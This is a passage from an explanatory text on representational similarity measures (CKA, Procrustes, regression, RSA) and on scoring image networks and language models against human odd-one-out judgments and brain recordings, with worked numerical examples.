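Rotating the axes or multiplying all activations by the same number doesn't change CKA, which is desirable. But CKA also hardly changes when a weaker part of the representation disappears, which may not be desirable. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) split a representation into principal components, which are independent directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and replaced one component with noise. CKA then falls roughly in proportion to the square of that component's variance. If a representation has two components with variances of 10 and 1, replacing the weaker one with noise leaves a CKA of about 10²/(10² + 1²), or 0.99. If the strong component separates animals from objects and the weak one separates safe animals from dangerous ones,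 a network could lose the second distinction entirely and still score 0.99.

A few unusual stimuli can have the opposite effect and lower CKA. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that CKA between two identical sets of representations drops sharply if one point in one set is moved far away. With tens of thousands of stimuli, it ends up close to zero. They also showed that moving a whole group of points, such as all the dogs, further from the rest can lower CKA sharply even though the same straight boundary still separates the groups with the same margin.

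The formula above has another problem when stimuli are few. It includes each stimulus's inner product with itself, and these entries dominate when units far outnumber stimuli. With 120 photographs and 4,096 units per network, as in Peterson and colleagues' comparison, two networks whose units produced independent random noise would have a CKA of about 0.97. Units in real networks are not independent, so the inflation is smaller. A corrected version sets the self-comparisons to zero, and Sucholutsky and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which it was better at detecting stimulus-driven agreement in brain data. Even without this bias, CKA needs far more stimuli than most sets of human judgments contain. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions stabilised at about 10,000 images and that one that focuses on near neighbours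 needed 30,000.

The Procrustes distance asks how well one cloud of points can be turned to fit the other:

d(X, Y) = the smallest value of arccos( ⟨X, YQ⟩ / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖) ) over all Q.

Here Q is any rotation or reflection, and ⟨X, YQ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If one system has fewer units, the researcher adds columns of zeros. Cloos and colleagues rescale the angle so that 1 means a perfect match. Like CKA, the resulting score does not change with rotation or overall scale, but it is much more sensitive to weak components. When noise replaces the weaker component in the example with variances of 10 and 1, the Procrustes score falls to about 0.73 and CKA to 0.99. Unlike ordinary CKA, the Procrustes distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, so two systems cannot both be very close to a third and far from each other. Williams considers this important for mapping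 or clustering many systems. A researcher who has only human judgments must construct an embedding before using either measure, and the result depends on how well that embedding fits.

Linear regression takes a different approach and predicts one system from the other. It finds a table of weights B that makes YB as close as possible to X, and scores the prediction as

R² = 1 − ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖².

Regression may stretch, shrink or drop any direction in Y, so the score doesn't reflect how prominent a signal is in Y, or what else Y contains. This flexibility can make the score meaningless. With 4,096 units and 120 photographs, regression can nearly always reproduce any target exactly, even random numbers. Researchers therefore penalise large weights (ridge regression) and test the predictions on stimuli not used for fitting. Ismayilzada and colleagues chose RSA because each of their participants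 had seen only about 23 stimuli per task, too few to fit a useful regression.

### When 99% and 1% trade places

Sucholutsky and colleagues give an example in which regression and RSA produce very different results. One system uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, and another uses the reverse proportions. The two systems would be identical under regression, since each contains both signals and suitable weights can recover them, but very dissimilar under RSA.

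Suppose, for example, that each system has 100 noiseless neurons, and that A and B vary independently but in the same way over many stimuli. The scores are then as follows.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, in either direction | 1.00 |
| Procrustes, rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match | 0.13 |
| Linear CKA | 0.02 |
| RSA, with Pearson's correlation of squared distances | 0.02 |

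The RSA figure follows from the distances. In the first system, the squared distance between two stimuli is 99 times their squared difference in A plus their squared difference in B, so its table mostly reflects A. In the second system the weights are reversed, so its table mostly reflects B.

The regression and RSA results are both correct, but they measure different things. Suppose the two features are whether something is alive and whether it is dangerous. Regression is the better way to test whether a network has any information about danger, while RSA is the better way to test whether it treats a snake as more like a rabbit or more like a loaded gun, which is where the two systems differ.

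The regression score is also perfect only if the neurons have no noise. Real neurons are noisy, and the noise averages out over 99 neurons but not in a single one. If each neuron's noise had the same variance as its signal, a researcher could predict only half the variance of a signal carried by a single neuron.

### Predicting in one direction and in the other

RSA, CKA and the Procrustes distance are symmetric, so swapping the two systems doesn't change the score. Regression is directional, so its score can depend on which system is used to predict the other. Suppose a person's representation contains only signal A, while a network's contains A and an equally strong signal B. Predicting the person's representation from the network's gives a score of 1.00, and predicting the network's from the person's gives 0.50. CKA gives 0.71 in both directions. Only the regression scores show that the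 network contains a signal the person lacks.

Sucholutsky and colleagues recommend symmetric measures for describing how alike two systems are, but acknowledge that these can hide which system contains more information or more noise. That difference may matter a great deal to someone overseeing a network, because the network could contain everything needed to predict a person's judgments and also many distinctions that no person makes.

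Comparisons with monkeys show such a gap. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (*Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, 2026) start from an earlier finding that networks predict neurons much better than the reverse. They used recordings from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques that saw 3,200 images, and trained a ResNet-50 to recognise when two altered images came from the same photograph. The neural responses explained only 12% of the variance in the network's units.

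Kostousov and colleagues then retrained the network, without using any neural data, with a penalty that made variance fall off more quickly from the strongest component to the weaker ones. In the most strongly affected networks, the neurons explained 29% of the units' variance. The harmonic mean of the scores in the two directions, which is low if either score is low, rose from about 20% to 31%.

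These gains came with worse prediction in the usual direction, from network to neurons. Kostousov and colleagues call the loss modest, but their rounded averages imply a drop from somewhere above 40% to about a third. The retrained networks also had fewer effective dimensions, and a simpler representation may be easier to predict from almost anything. Part of the original gap may also come from the recordings, because 168 sites cover only a small part of the cortex and can hardly account for thousands of network units. The experiment shows that training can change the asymmetry, but it is weaker evidence that the network became more like a brain.

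### When the human side is a brain recording

The same measures work when the researcher replaces human judgments with brain activity, but several things change.

Brain recordings give more than one human matrix. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood flow in thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and gives a matrix for each brain region. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head and gives a matrix for each moment. *Reconstructing feedback representations in the ventral visual pathway* compares every layer of a model with both kinds, producing a score for each region and a curve over time for each participant. A claim that a network is "brain-like" therefore has to specify the region and the time.

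The choice of brain region can change the conclusion. Mehta and Bonner trained networks to sort photographs into between 2 and 64 broad groups and compared them with the same architecture trained on 1,000 categories. In higher visual areas of both people and macaques, some networks trained on as few as eight groups scored at least as well as the 1,000-category version. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, an untrained network matched the macaque recordings better than any trained one. They attribute this to the architecture, which processes neighbouring parts of an image together even before training. A high score for V1 is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything.

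Brain data is also noisier than pooled judgments, so researchers first reduce the noise. Mehta and Bonner kept only voxels and electrodes above set levels of reliability, and Kostousov and colleagues averaged 50 presentations of each image. The final score then describes only the part of the brain that the equipment measured well. Repeating presentations takes time, which limits the number of stimuli, especially when the task is more demanding than looking at pictures.

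Neural recordings also differ from judgments in having units that a regression can predict. This has made regression popular in neuroscience, but we may not learn much about a model from how well it predicts. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine networks with human inferior temporal cortex, using 62 photographs of objects. After training, and with each network's components weighted to fit the brain data, all nine predicted the data well. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* describes a case in which the models that predicted neurons best were inconsistent with key properties of the neural circuit.

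Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2024) argue in *Predictivity and specificity for model-brain alignment methods* that a good method should both predict responses accurately and distinguish the target area from others. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) applies a similar standard to models. It compares a model's pattern of scores across brain regions with the pattern obtained by comparing one brain with another.

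Someone who wants to predict how a person will group things needs data on judgments, even if brain recordings seem more direct. People's judgments can reflect distinctions that activity in their inferior temporal cortex does not, as in Kriegeskorte and Kievit's comparison.

### The same models in a different order

The choice of measure can change how models rank. Cloos and colleagues compared task-optimised recurrent networks of several designs, which process information over time, with recordings from two areas of monkey cortex. The monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots and ignore the other. Which networks were closest to the neural data depended on the measure, and so did whether most networks did better than simple baselines made from altered versions of the recordings.

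Cloos and colleagues then started from random noise and adjusted it to raise one similarity score at a time, checking as they went how well a simple classifier could read the monkey's task from the adjusted data. For one dataset, the score at which the classifier could recover 90% of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. The threshold for a given measure also varied between datasets. For Procrustes, it was 0.5 in one and 0.8 in another. CKA and unpenalised regression scores could come close to 1 while some of the task information was still missing.

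The experiment does not show that trained networks reach high scores in this way, and Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend partly on how they adjusted the noise. But the results do show that no fixed value, such as 0.8, counts as a good score for every measure. In the dataset they examined, a high Procrustes score also guaranteed a high CKA, but not vice versa.

Davari and colleagues also showed a related problem in networks that people use. They adjusted the networks' internal representations to raise or lower CKA while barely changing what the networks did. This undermines CKA as evidence about function, though less so for networks that nobody has manipulated.

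The disagreement is wider across whole benchmarks. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) analysed scores from Brain-Score, a collection of tests that compare vision networks with brains and behaviour. Across 80 models and 69 tests, the average correlation between tests was only 0.198. The two models with the best overall scores ranked 71st and 75th on the neural tests. They ranked highest overall because the overall score is a simple average, and the behavioural scores were higher and varied more. Averaging ranks instead of scores gave an order that correlated only 0.47 with the original.

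Ahlert and colleagues found that, across the 42 models with all the necessary scores, odd-one-out scores agreed more with tests based on primary visual cortex (V1) than with other behavioural tests or tests based on inferior temporal cortex. This is surprising, because choosing the odd one out among a cat, a dog and a candelabra seems to depend on knowing what the objects are. Assuming that all the tests are sound, they conclude that alignment with human perception has several dimensions. However, the tests differ in stimuli, species and task as well as in formula, so we cannot tell from the low correlations how much of the disagreement comes from the measures alone.

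Soni and colleagues (2024) address that question more directly by applying several measures to the same brain datasets and models. A later version of the survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023) reports that the measures led to inconsistent conclusions, some of which undermine published claims. It adds that researchers often chose a measure because others used it or because it was mathematically elegant, rather than because it suited their problem.

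Different measures sometimes agree. Mehta and Bonner repeated their brain comparisons with ridge regression and found similar trends, which makes their result on broad categories more convincing than if they had used RSA alone.

### Choosing a measure by the claim

Williams advises in The Transmitter that researchers report several measures, since no single one can capture everything about a brain or a network. That helps, but a researcher who reports ten measures can still emphasise whichever looks best. It is safer to decide first what claim the score should support, and then choose the measure that would give a low score if that claim were false.

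- For a claim that people and a network find the same things alike, use RSA with a rank correlation. It needs no fitting and works directly with human judgments.
- For a claim that a network contains the information needed to predict people's answers or brain activity, use regression, test it on new stimuli and state the direction. For a claim that neither system contains much that the other lacks, report both directions.
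- For a claim that two systems share the same arrangement of points, including its weaker dimensions, use the Procrustes distance.
- For finding which layers of two networks correspond, use the corrected version of CKA with thousands of stimuli, and check for outliers.
- For a claim that one model is closer to people than another, compare both models on the same bootstrap samples, then repeat the comparison with a measure of a different kind. If the order changes, the claim holds only for the measure that produced it.

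None of these measures was designed to predict what a network will do. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) proposes judging them by whether differences in behaviour show up as differences in representational similarity. An overseer has good reason to adopt that standard and to prefer a measure that has met it on similar models and tasks.

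## Scoring a network on odd-one-out triplets

RSA compares a network with a human dissimilarity matrix, but an odd-one-out experiment records choices rather than distances. A researcher can use these choices directly by giving the network the same triplets. The network's odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which it picks the same item as the person. Guessing gives an accuracy of one third, and the noise ceiling on THINGS is about 67%, so the usable range is only about 34 percentage points.

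### The zero-shot score

An image network can't answer a question about three photographs, so researchers infer its choice from its activations. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler and colleagues compute the similarity of each pair of images and count the image outside the most similar pair as the network's odd one out.

They use cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two lists of activations divided by the lengths of both:

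cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ · ‖y‖).

The cosine similarity of the dog at (1, 2) and the fish at (2, 1) is (2 + 2) / (√5 × √5), or 0.8. Doubling all the dog's activations would leave it at 0.8, because cosine similarity depends on the direction of each list, not its length. In their tests, the accuracy with cosine similarity was nearly always similar to or better than with the plain inner product.

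The score is zero-shot because nothing is fitted to human data. It depends on the layer, and later layers generally scored higher. For networks trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, the reported score is the better of those from the last hidden layer and the output layer. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) applies the cosine rule to embeddings from 162 vision models, with 4.58 million human choices.

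### Why a triplet score and a correlation can disagree

The four photographs from the RSA example form four triplets. With the same invented distances, the person and the network choose as follows.

| Triplet | Person's closest pair | Person's odd one out | Network's closest pair | Network's odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, fish, apple | dog, fish (0.30) | apple | fish, apple (0.4) | dog |
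| dog, fish, car | dog, fish (0.30) | car | dog, car (0.5) | fish |
| dog, apple, car | dog, apple (0.80) | car | dog, car (0.5) | apple |
| fish, apple, car | fish, apple (0.70) | car | fish, apple (0.4) | car |

The network matches the person on one of the four triplets. Its accuracy of 25% is below chance, although its rank correlation with the person is about 0.43.

The two scores use different comparisons. The six distances can be paired for comparison in 15 ways, and the person and the network agree on 10 of them, so the correlation is positive. The network matches the person on a triplet only if it ranks the person's closest pair ahead of both other pairs, which takes two comparisons per triplet, or eight in all. The network gets five of these eight right, but its three errors fall in three different triplets, so it matches the person on only one of the four. The other seven comparisons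 affect only the correlation. One of them is whether the dog and the fish are closer than the apple and the car, which no triplet can test because it involves four items.

A network can also score higher on triplets than on rank correlation. If its distances were 0.1 for dog and fish, 0.2 for dog and apple, 0.3 for dog and car, 0.4 for fish and apple, 0.5 for fish and car, and 0.6 for apple and car, it would match the person on all four triplets, but its rank correlation would be only 0.60.

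Chance affects the scores far less with hundreds of thousands of triplets than with four, but the two scores still measure different things, so a network may rank differently on each.

### Turning similarities into probabilities

Counting matches treats a near tie in the same way as an obvious choice. To distinguish them, researchers turn the three similarities into probabilities with a function called the softmax. For a triplet of a, b and c, the researcher first computes a value for each pair, such as v(a, b) = exp(s(a, b)/T) for a and b. The probability that c is the odd one out is then that pair's share of the total:

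p(c) = v(a, b) / [v(a, b) + v(a, c) + v(b, c)].

Here s is the similarity of a pair, and exp raises e, about 2.718, to the given power. The temperature T sets how strongly a small difference in similarity affects the choice. The calculation below is for the dog, the fish and the apple, with similarity defined as one minus the network's distance and a temperature of 0.1.

| Odd one out | Pair kept | Similarity | exp(similarity/0.1) | Probability |
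|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | fish, apple | 0.6 | 403.4 | 0.84 |
| apple | dog, fish | 0.4 | 54.6 | 0.11 |
| fish | dog, apple | 0.3 | 20.1 | 0.04 |

The person chose the apple, which the network gives a probability of only 0.11. At a temperature of 1, the three probabilities would be 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29, so the network would seem to favor no option strongly. Changing the temperature doesn't affect the order of the probabilities or the accuracy, but a claim about a network's confidence means little unless the temperature is given.

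Muttenthaler and colleagues set the temperature to match a network's confidence to its accuracy, so that choices with a probability of 70% agree with people about 70% of the time. This makes an inaccurate network less confident. Avitan and Golan wanted to simulate human answers, so they set the temperature to make each network's answers as variable as people's, however accurate the network was.

### Fitting a linear probe

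A network may get a low zero-shot score because it lacks the features that people use, or because it has them but gives them the wrong weight. Suppose one unit responds to animals and another to streets. A dog on a street is at (1, 2), a fish at (1, 0) and a car on a street at (0, 2). The inner products are 1 for dog and fish, 4 for dog and car, and 0 for fish and car, so the network's odd one out is the fish. Doubling the animal unit and halving the street unit changes the inner products to 4, 1 and 0, so the odd one out becomes the car.

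A linear probe learns such changes from human choices. It multiplies each image's activations x by a table of weights W, which can stretch, shrink or mix the units, and takes the inner product of the results as the similarity:

s(i, j) = (Wxᵢ) · (Wxⱼ).

The fitting procedure looks for the W that minimises

−(average of log p(the person's choice)) + λ‖W‖².

The first term is small when the softmax assigns high probabilities to the answers people gave. In the worked example, the person's choice has a probability of 0.11 and adds about 2.2 to the sum before averaging. If the person had chosen the dog, that choice would have added only 0.17.

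The second term regularises the probe by penalising large weights, as ridge regression does, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a layer of 4,096 units, W has about 16.8 million entries, but Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted each probe to only about 433,000 triplets.

This penalty has a drawback, however. It pulls W towards zero, where every pair has the same similarity and the network's original arrangement is lost. Avitan and Golan note that a strong penalty can push the probed score below the zero-shot score. They instead penalise the distance between W and the nearest table that multiplies every unit by the same number:

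R(W) = ‖W‖² − (the sum of W's diagonal entries)² / p,

where p is the number of units. In the street example, the original penalty on W would be 2² + 0.5², or 4.25. The new one is 4.25 − 2.5²/2, or 1.125. Multiplying both units by 1.25 would cost nothing, since it changes no choice. Under a very strong penalty of this kind, the probe simply returns the network's original choices.

### Why the test needs new images

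Anyone fitting a probe has to test it on data it hasn't seen. Holding back some triplets isn't enough, because all the triplets are drawn from the same 1,854 photographs. In the first THINGS release, each photograph appears in more than 2,300 triplets on average. A probe could learn from the training triplets how similar people find these particular photographs, and then answer the test triplets without having learned anything that applies to new photographs.

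The VICE embedding predicts about 64% of human choices, although it positions each photograph using only such choices and no image data. A probe on a layer with more units than there are photographs could do much the same. As with unpenalised regression, the probe could fit human choices even if the network produced only noise, and the network would then score well on held-out triplets.

Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore split the photographs into a training set (two thirds) and a test set (one third), and kept only triplets whose three photographs were all in the same set. The chance of this is (2/3)³, or 30%, for the training set and (1/3)³, or 4%, for the test set, so they discarded about two thirds of the triplets. That left about 433,000 for training and 54,000 for testing. They repeated the process so that each third served as the test set once. Because the task uses one THINGS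 photograph per concept, the concepts in the test set are also absent from the training set.

### What makes an image network agree with people

The usual starting point for this kind of scoring is a study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, which compared nearly 80 pretrained image networks. The networks had learned from labels, captions, or photographs alone. The table shows some of the results, in percent. ImageNet accuracy is the share of ImageNet test photographs that a network labels correctly.

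| Network | How it trained | ImageNet accuracy | Zero-shot | With probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet labels | 56.5 | 50.5 | 53.8 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels, standard objective | 76.9 | 50.9 | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels, cosine objective | 77.9 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet labels | 75.1 | 37.0 | 51.4 |
| SimCLR | ImageNet photographs without labels, contrastive | 69.7 | 47.3 | 56.4 |
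| SwAV | ImageNet photographs without labels, non-contrastive | 74.9 | 42.3 | 51.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | photographs with captions | 83.9 | 46.7 | 60.6 |
| ViT-G/14 | about 3 billion labelled photographs | 89.0 | 53.9 | 61.2 |

A network's ImageNet accuracy barely predicts its zero-shot score. Across all the networks, the correlation between the two was 0.099, so accuracy accounts for about 1% of the variance in the score. AlexNet labels far fewer photographs correctly than ViT-L/16 but matches people's odd-one-out choices much more often.

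The triplet format itself might have caused this. A separate test used 50,000 triplets from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs whose categories fall into 20 broader groups. Two images in each triplet came from one group and the third from another, so the correct answer didn't depend on human opinion. Networks' accuracy on these triplets had a correlation of 0.70 with their ImageNet accuracy. Networks that label images well therefore tend to find the odd one out when category membership decides it, so their shortfall is specific to human judgments.

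The training objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve, had a large effect. For ResNet-50, label smoothing, a common adjustment to the objective, lowered the zero-shot score to 45.8%, while the cosine objective raised it to 52.8%. ImageNet accuracy differed by less than a percentage point between these versions. Among networks trained without labels, contrastive networks did better than non-contrastive ones. Contrastive networks learn to place two altered versions of a photograph close together and different photographs far apart, while non-contrastive networks train only on the matching versions.

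Architecture mattered much less. Going from Inception-V1 to the larger NASNet-L under the same objective added about 7 points of ImageNet accuracy but only about one point of odd-one-out accuracy. The number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) also showed no relationship to agreement with people.

The effect of training data is clearest after probing. Networks trained on captions, and the one trained on 3 billion labelled photographs, all reached about 60% to 61.5%. Networks trained only on ImageNet stayed below 57%. These groups differ in more than their data, so the comparison is weaker than the one between versions of ResNet-50. The caption-trained networks scored alike even though they had seen between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, so more data of the same kind didn't seem to help much. Networks trained on EcoSet, a collection built partly to make networks more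 human-like, scored lower than those trained on ImageNet.

CLIP ViT-L/14 shows why it helps to report both scores. Its zero-shot score of 46.7% makes it look less human-like than AlexNet, but the probe raises CLIP's score by 14 points and AlexNet's by only 3. CLIP evidently contains much more of the information behind people's choices than AlexNet does, though its own distances don't reflect this. The zero-shot score is the better measure of how the network itself groups things.

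Muttenthaler and colleagues applied the weights fitted to THINGS, unchanged, to the two collections of photographs that other people had arranged on a screen. RSA correlations with the human matrices rose substantially in both, so the probes had learned something about human similarity that carries over to other images, people and tasks. The network with the best probed score isn't necessarily the most human-like, however. When Avitan and Golan tested 20 networks, each step from no fitting to a full table of weights raised accuracy, but at the last step no network was significantly better than all the others. In their simulations, the best-scoring network was often not the one that had produced the data.

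### Questioning a language model

Researchers can test a language model with words, either by reading its activations, as with an image network, or by putting the question in a prompt and recording the answer. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) did both with the same models and words, using 2,539 triplets in which people had said which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, the anchor. Chance accuracy with two options is one half, so these scores aren't comparable with those on THINGS.

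To score activations, they fed each word to the model separately and recorded the activations at its last token. They subtracted the average over all words, because cosine similarity depends on where the origin is, and chose the target word with the higher cosine similarity to the anchor. To score answers, they asked the model which target word was closer in meaning to the anchor and told it to reply with one word. They randomised the order of the options in case a model favoured one position, and counted any other reply as invalid. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the human majority for models trained to follow instructions.

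| Model (number of parameters) | From activations, best layer | From answers | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenELM (450 million) | 81 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion) | 80 | 44 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 80 | 48 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 81 | 69 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 82 | 82 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 82 | 83 | 3 |

The average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time. Even the smallest models come close to this when scored by their activations, but some do no better than a coin toss when prompted for an answer. OpenELM failed because it gave invalid replies, but the small Qwen and Llama models gave valid answers that didn't match people's. A poor prompted score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks human-like representations. The activation scores are slightly inflated because each comes from the best of many layers, but that can't account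 for gaps of more than 30 points between the two scores.

Models that often agreed with the majority still differed from people in some ways. For the anchor "cat", most people chose "meow" over "rat", while every model without instruction training chose "rat". Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes choose by association where models choose by type, though they base this on a handful of examples. The models' similarities were also a poor guide to how divided people were, as the correlation between the clarity of a model's preference and the agreement among people stayed below 0.4.

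Prompting works on closed commercial models, whose activations outsiders can't read, and it avoids having to choose a layer, which is unclear even with an open model. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, add that it is fairer to give people and models the same test. They asked each of 77 open models 35,000 questions about which of two items is more similar to a third, using 128 THINGS concepts. They then fitted an embedding to each model's answers, as researchers do with people's, and measured how much of the variance in the human embedding it explained after a Procrustes fit.

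Instruction training was the best predictor of agreement. Larger models also agreed more with people (a correlation of 0.45), which was not true of the image networks, but size added little once the analysis included the models' other features. These results may partly reflect how well a model handles the question. Linhardt and colleagues found that instruction training raised activation scores, which don't involve a question, by 10 to 20 points in two families of models and barely changed them in others. So instruction training seems to change the representations of some models and mainly the answers of others.

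General ability wasn't enough for a high score. Several open models agreed with people more than the much more capable GPT-5.4 did. FastText, an older and far smaller system that gives each word one fixed embedding, also did notably well. Models trained on images as well as text agreed with people no more than text-only models did, and slightly less after Studdiford and colleagues controlled for other features. But they tested few such models, and all their evidence is correlational.

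Other studies have found closer alignment between prompted models and humans. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes work by Du and colleagues, who collected odd-one-out choices on all 1,854 THINGS objects from ChatGPT-3.5 and from Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which accepts images. The embedding fitted to each model's choices aligned strongly with the human embedding. Researchers can also prompt models for ratings. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4's ratings of colours and consonants produce maps that resemble human ones, although the model has never seen a colour or heard a sound.

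Researchers can also combine the two approaches. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gives a model examples that pair descriptions with words, extracts its representations of concepts in that context, and uses them to predict over 450,000 human odd-one-out choices. The examples specify the task, and the model doesn't have to produce an answer in the right format.

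### Letting similarity depend on context

All these scores give each pair one fixed similarity, but how alike two things seem to people depends on what else they see. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed similarities pairs the canoe with the cart, since both are vehicles, and makes the dog the odd one out. When people also saw a picture of a deer as context, they paired the dog with the cart, which has an animal in it, and made the canoe the odd one out.

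Their method first applies a probe to the image embeddings and scales each to length one. It then computes the similarity of images i and j in the context c as

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ,

where A_c is a table of weights that a small trained network produces from the context image. Suppose the embeddings have one number for animals and one for vehicles, with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the cart at (0.6, 0.8). Without context, the cart has a similarity of 0.6 with the dog and 0.8 with the canoe. If the deer makes A_c double the animal feature's contribution and halve that of the vehicle feature, the similarities become 1.2 and 0.4, and the canoe is the odd one out.

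They tested this on about 126,000 held-out triplets, each with a context image. The table gives the accuracy in percent for three networks.

| Network | As it is | With a fixed probe | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (trained with labels) | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| SigLIP (trained with captions) | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| DINOv2 (trained on photographs alone) | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |

Context raises the fixed probe's score by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. The "up to 15%" in the paper's abstract is a relative improvement. An earlier project involving several of the same researchers had fine-tuned versions of these networks towards human judgments. Context still added 8 to 9 points for those versions, so the fine-tuning had not made it redundant.

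Part of the gain is unsurprising, because the people had seen the context image and the fixed probe had not. The way the triplets were built may also inflate it. In the original experiment, people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. Born and colleagues turned each answer into six triplets by combining the two chosen pictures with each of the six rejected ones, and counted the rejected picture as the odd one out. They acknowledge that this assumes the two chosen pictures are more like each other than like the rejected one. But if the central picture showed a dog on a beach, someone might well choose another dog and an empty beach, which may not look much alike. A model could also do well on such triplets by finding the picture least like the central one, without comparing the three pictures with one another. Collecting odd-one-out choices from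 people who see the same triplet in several contexts would be a more direct test.

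## Finding which dimensions people and networks share

Two networks could each match people on 55% of triplets, one because it groups objects by use and the other because it groups them by colour, and an overall score wouldn't distinguish them. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva et al., 2025) raises the same problem for comparisons between vision models and breaks the alignment down by concept. To do something similar with people, a researcher can infer the dimensions behind their choices. A dimension is a property, such as being an animal or being red, that each stimulus has to some degree.

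### Learning dimensions from choices alone

Zheng and colleagues developed a method for this called Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE). It gives each object a list of numbers, which start out random. As with a linear probe, inner products give the similarities and the softmax turns them into probabilities. SPoSE then adjusts the numbers to minimise

−(sum of log p(the person's choice) over all triplets) + λ · (sum of all numbers in the embedding),

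and allows no number to fall below zero. Unlike a probe, it uses no images or activations.

Because the numbers cannot be negative, each one can be read as how much of a property an object has. The second term, the sparsity penalty, pushes a number to zero unless it helps to predict choices. Zheng and colleagues chose the penalty's strength, λ, by checking predictions on a held-out tenth of the triplets.

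These constraints also help to fix the axes, since without them a rotated embedding would predict the choices equally well. Suppose the dog is at (1, 0) and the car at (0, 1). A rotation of 45 degrees moves them to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). SPoSE does not allow this version because it contains a negative number. Even without that rule, the penalty would favour the original axes, because the absolute values add up to 2 before the rotation and 2.83 after it.

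The penalty also removes redundant dimensions. If two dimensions have identical values, they can be merged without changing the similarities. An object with a 1 on both would have about 1.41 on the merged dimension, because 1² + 1² ≈ 1.41², and its penalty would fall from 2 to 1.41. A penalty on squared values, like the one used for linear probes, would be 2 either way, so it wouldn't favor merging them. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and had 49 left after discarding those close to zero. Half of the objects had nonzero values on 14 dimensions or fewer.

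To test the method on unfamiliar combinations, they refitted it without any triplet that contained two of their 48 densely sampled objects. Its predicted similarities among those objects still correlated at 0.90 with the measured ones. However, roughly a fifth of the individual dimensions depended partly on the random starting point. Eleven more runs from different starting points gave 47 to 50 dimensions, and on average about 39 of them matched between any two runs with a correlation of at least 0.8.

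### Deciding how many dimensions to keep

SPoSE leaves the researcher to decide how close to zero a dimension must be before it goes, and when to stop fitting. Muttenthaler and colleagues designed VICE to settle both questions by rule. In place of each single number, it learns a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation, which shows how uncertain the value is. This approach is called variational inference. With n triplets, VICE minimises the average over random draws of

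−(average of log p(the person's choice)) + (log q(X) − log p(X)) / n.

Here X is an embedding drawn from the bell curves. VICE sets any negative values in X to zero before predicting the choices. The term q(X) is the probability density of X under those curves, and p(X) is its density under a prior, an assumption about what values are likely before seeing any data.

SPoSE's penalty amounts to assuming that values become steadily rarer as they get larger. Muttenthaler and colleagues looked at the two most important SPoSE dimensions and instead found many values at zero and a broad spread above it. VICE's prior therefore combines a narrow bell curve around zero (the "spike") with a wide one (the "slab"). The spike pulls irrelevant values towards zero, while the slab lets large values stay large with little shrinkage. Because the prior's term is divided by n, it affects the result most when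 data are scarce.

VICE keeps a dimension only if more than five objects have a value on it that is above zero with at least 95% probability, after a correction for the number of checks. Before the correction, an object with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 would pass, at 99.9%, but with a standard deviation of 0.3 it would fail, at 84%. Fitting stops when the number of dimensions has stayed the same for a set period, such as 500 passes through the data.

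On the first THINGS release, VICE kept 44 dimensions on average and SPoSE 52, with almost the same accuracy (63.8% and 63.7%). VICE's dimensions also recurred more often across runs. The difference in accuracy was much larger with only 5% of the training data, when SPoSE did barely better than guessing. On triplets of 36 foods, VICE needed 5 dimensions and SPoSE 16 for about the same accuracy.

These counts are a poor guide to how many properties people use. Different methods produced 44 and 52 dimensions from the same judgments, and SPoSE produced 66 from the larger THINGS release.

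### How a dimension gets its name

Neither method labels the dimensions it finds, so a researcher names each one by sorting the objects by their value on it and deciding what the top ones have in common. If these are a dog, a beetle and a bison, the researcher labels the dimension "animal-related".

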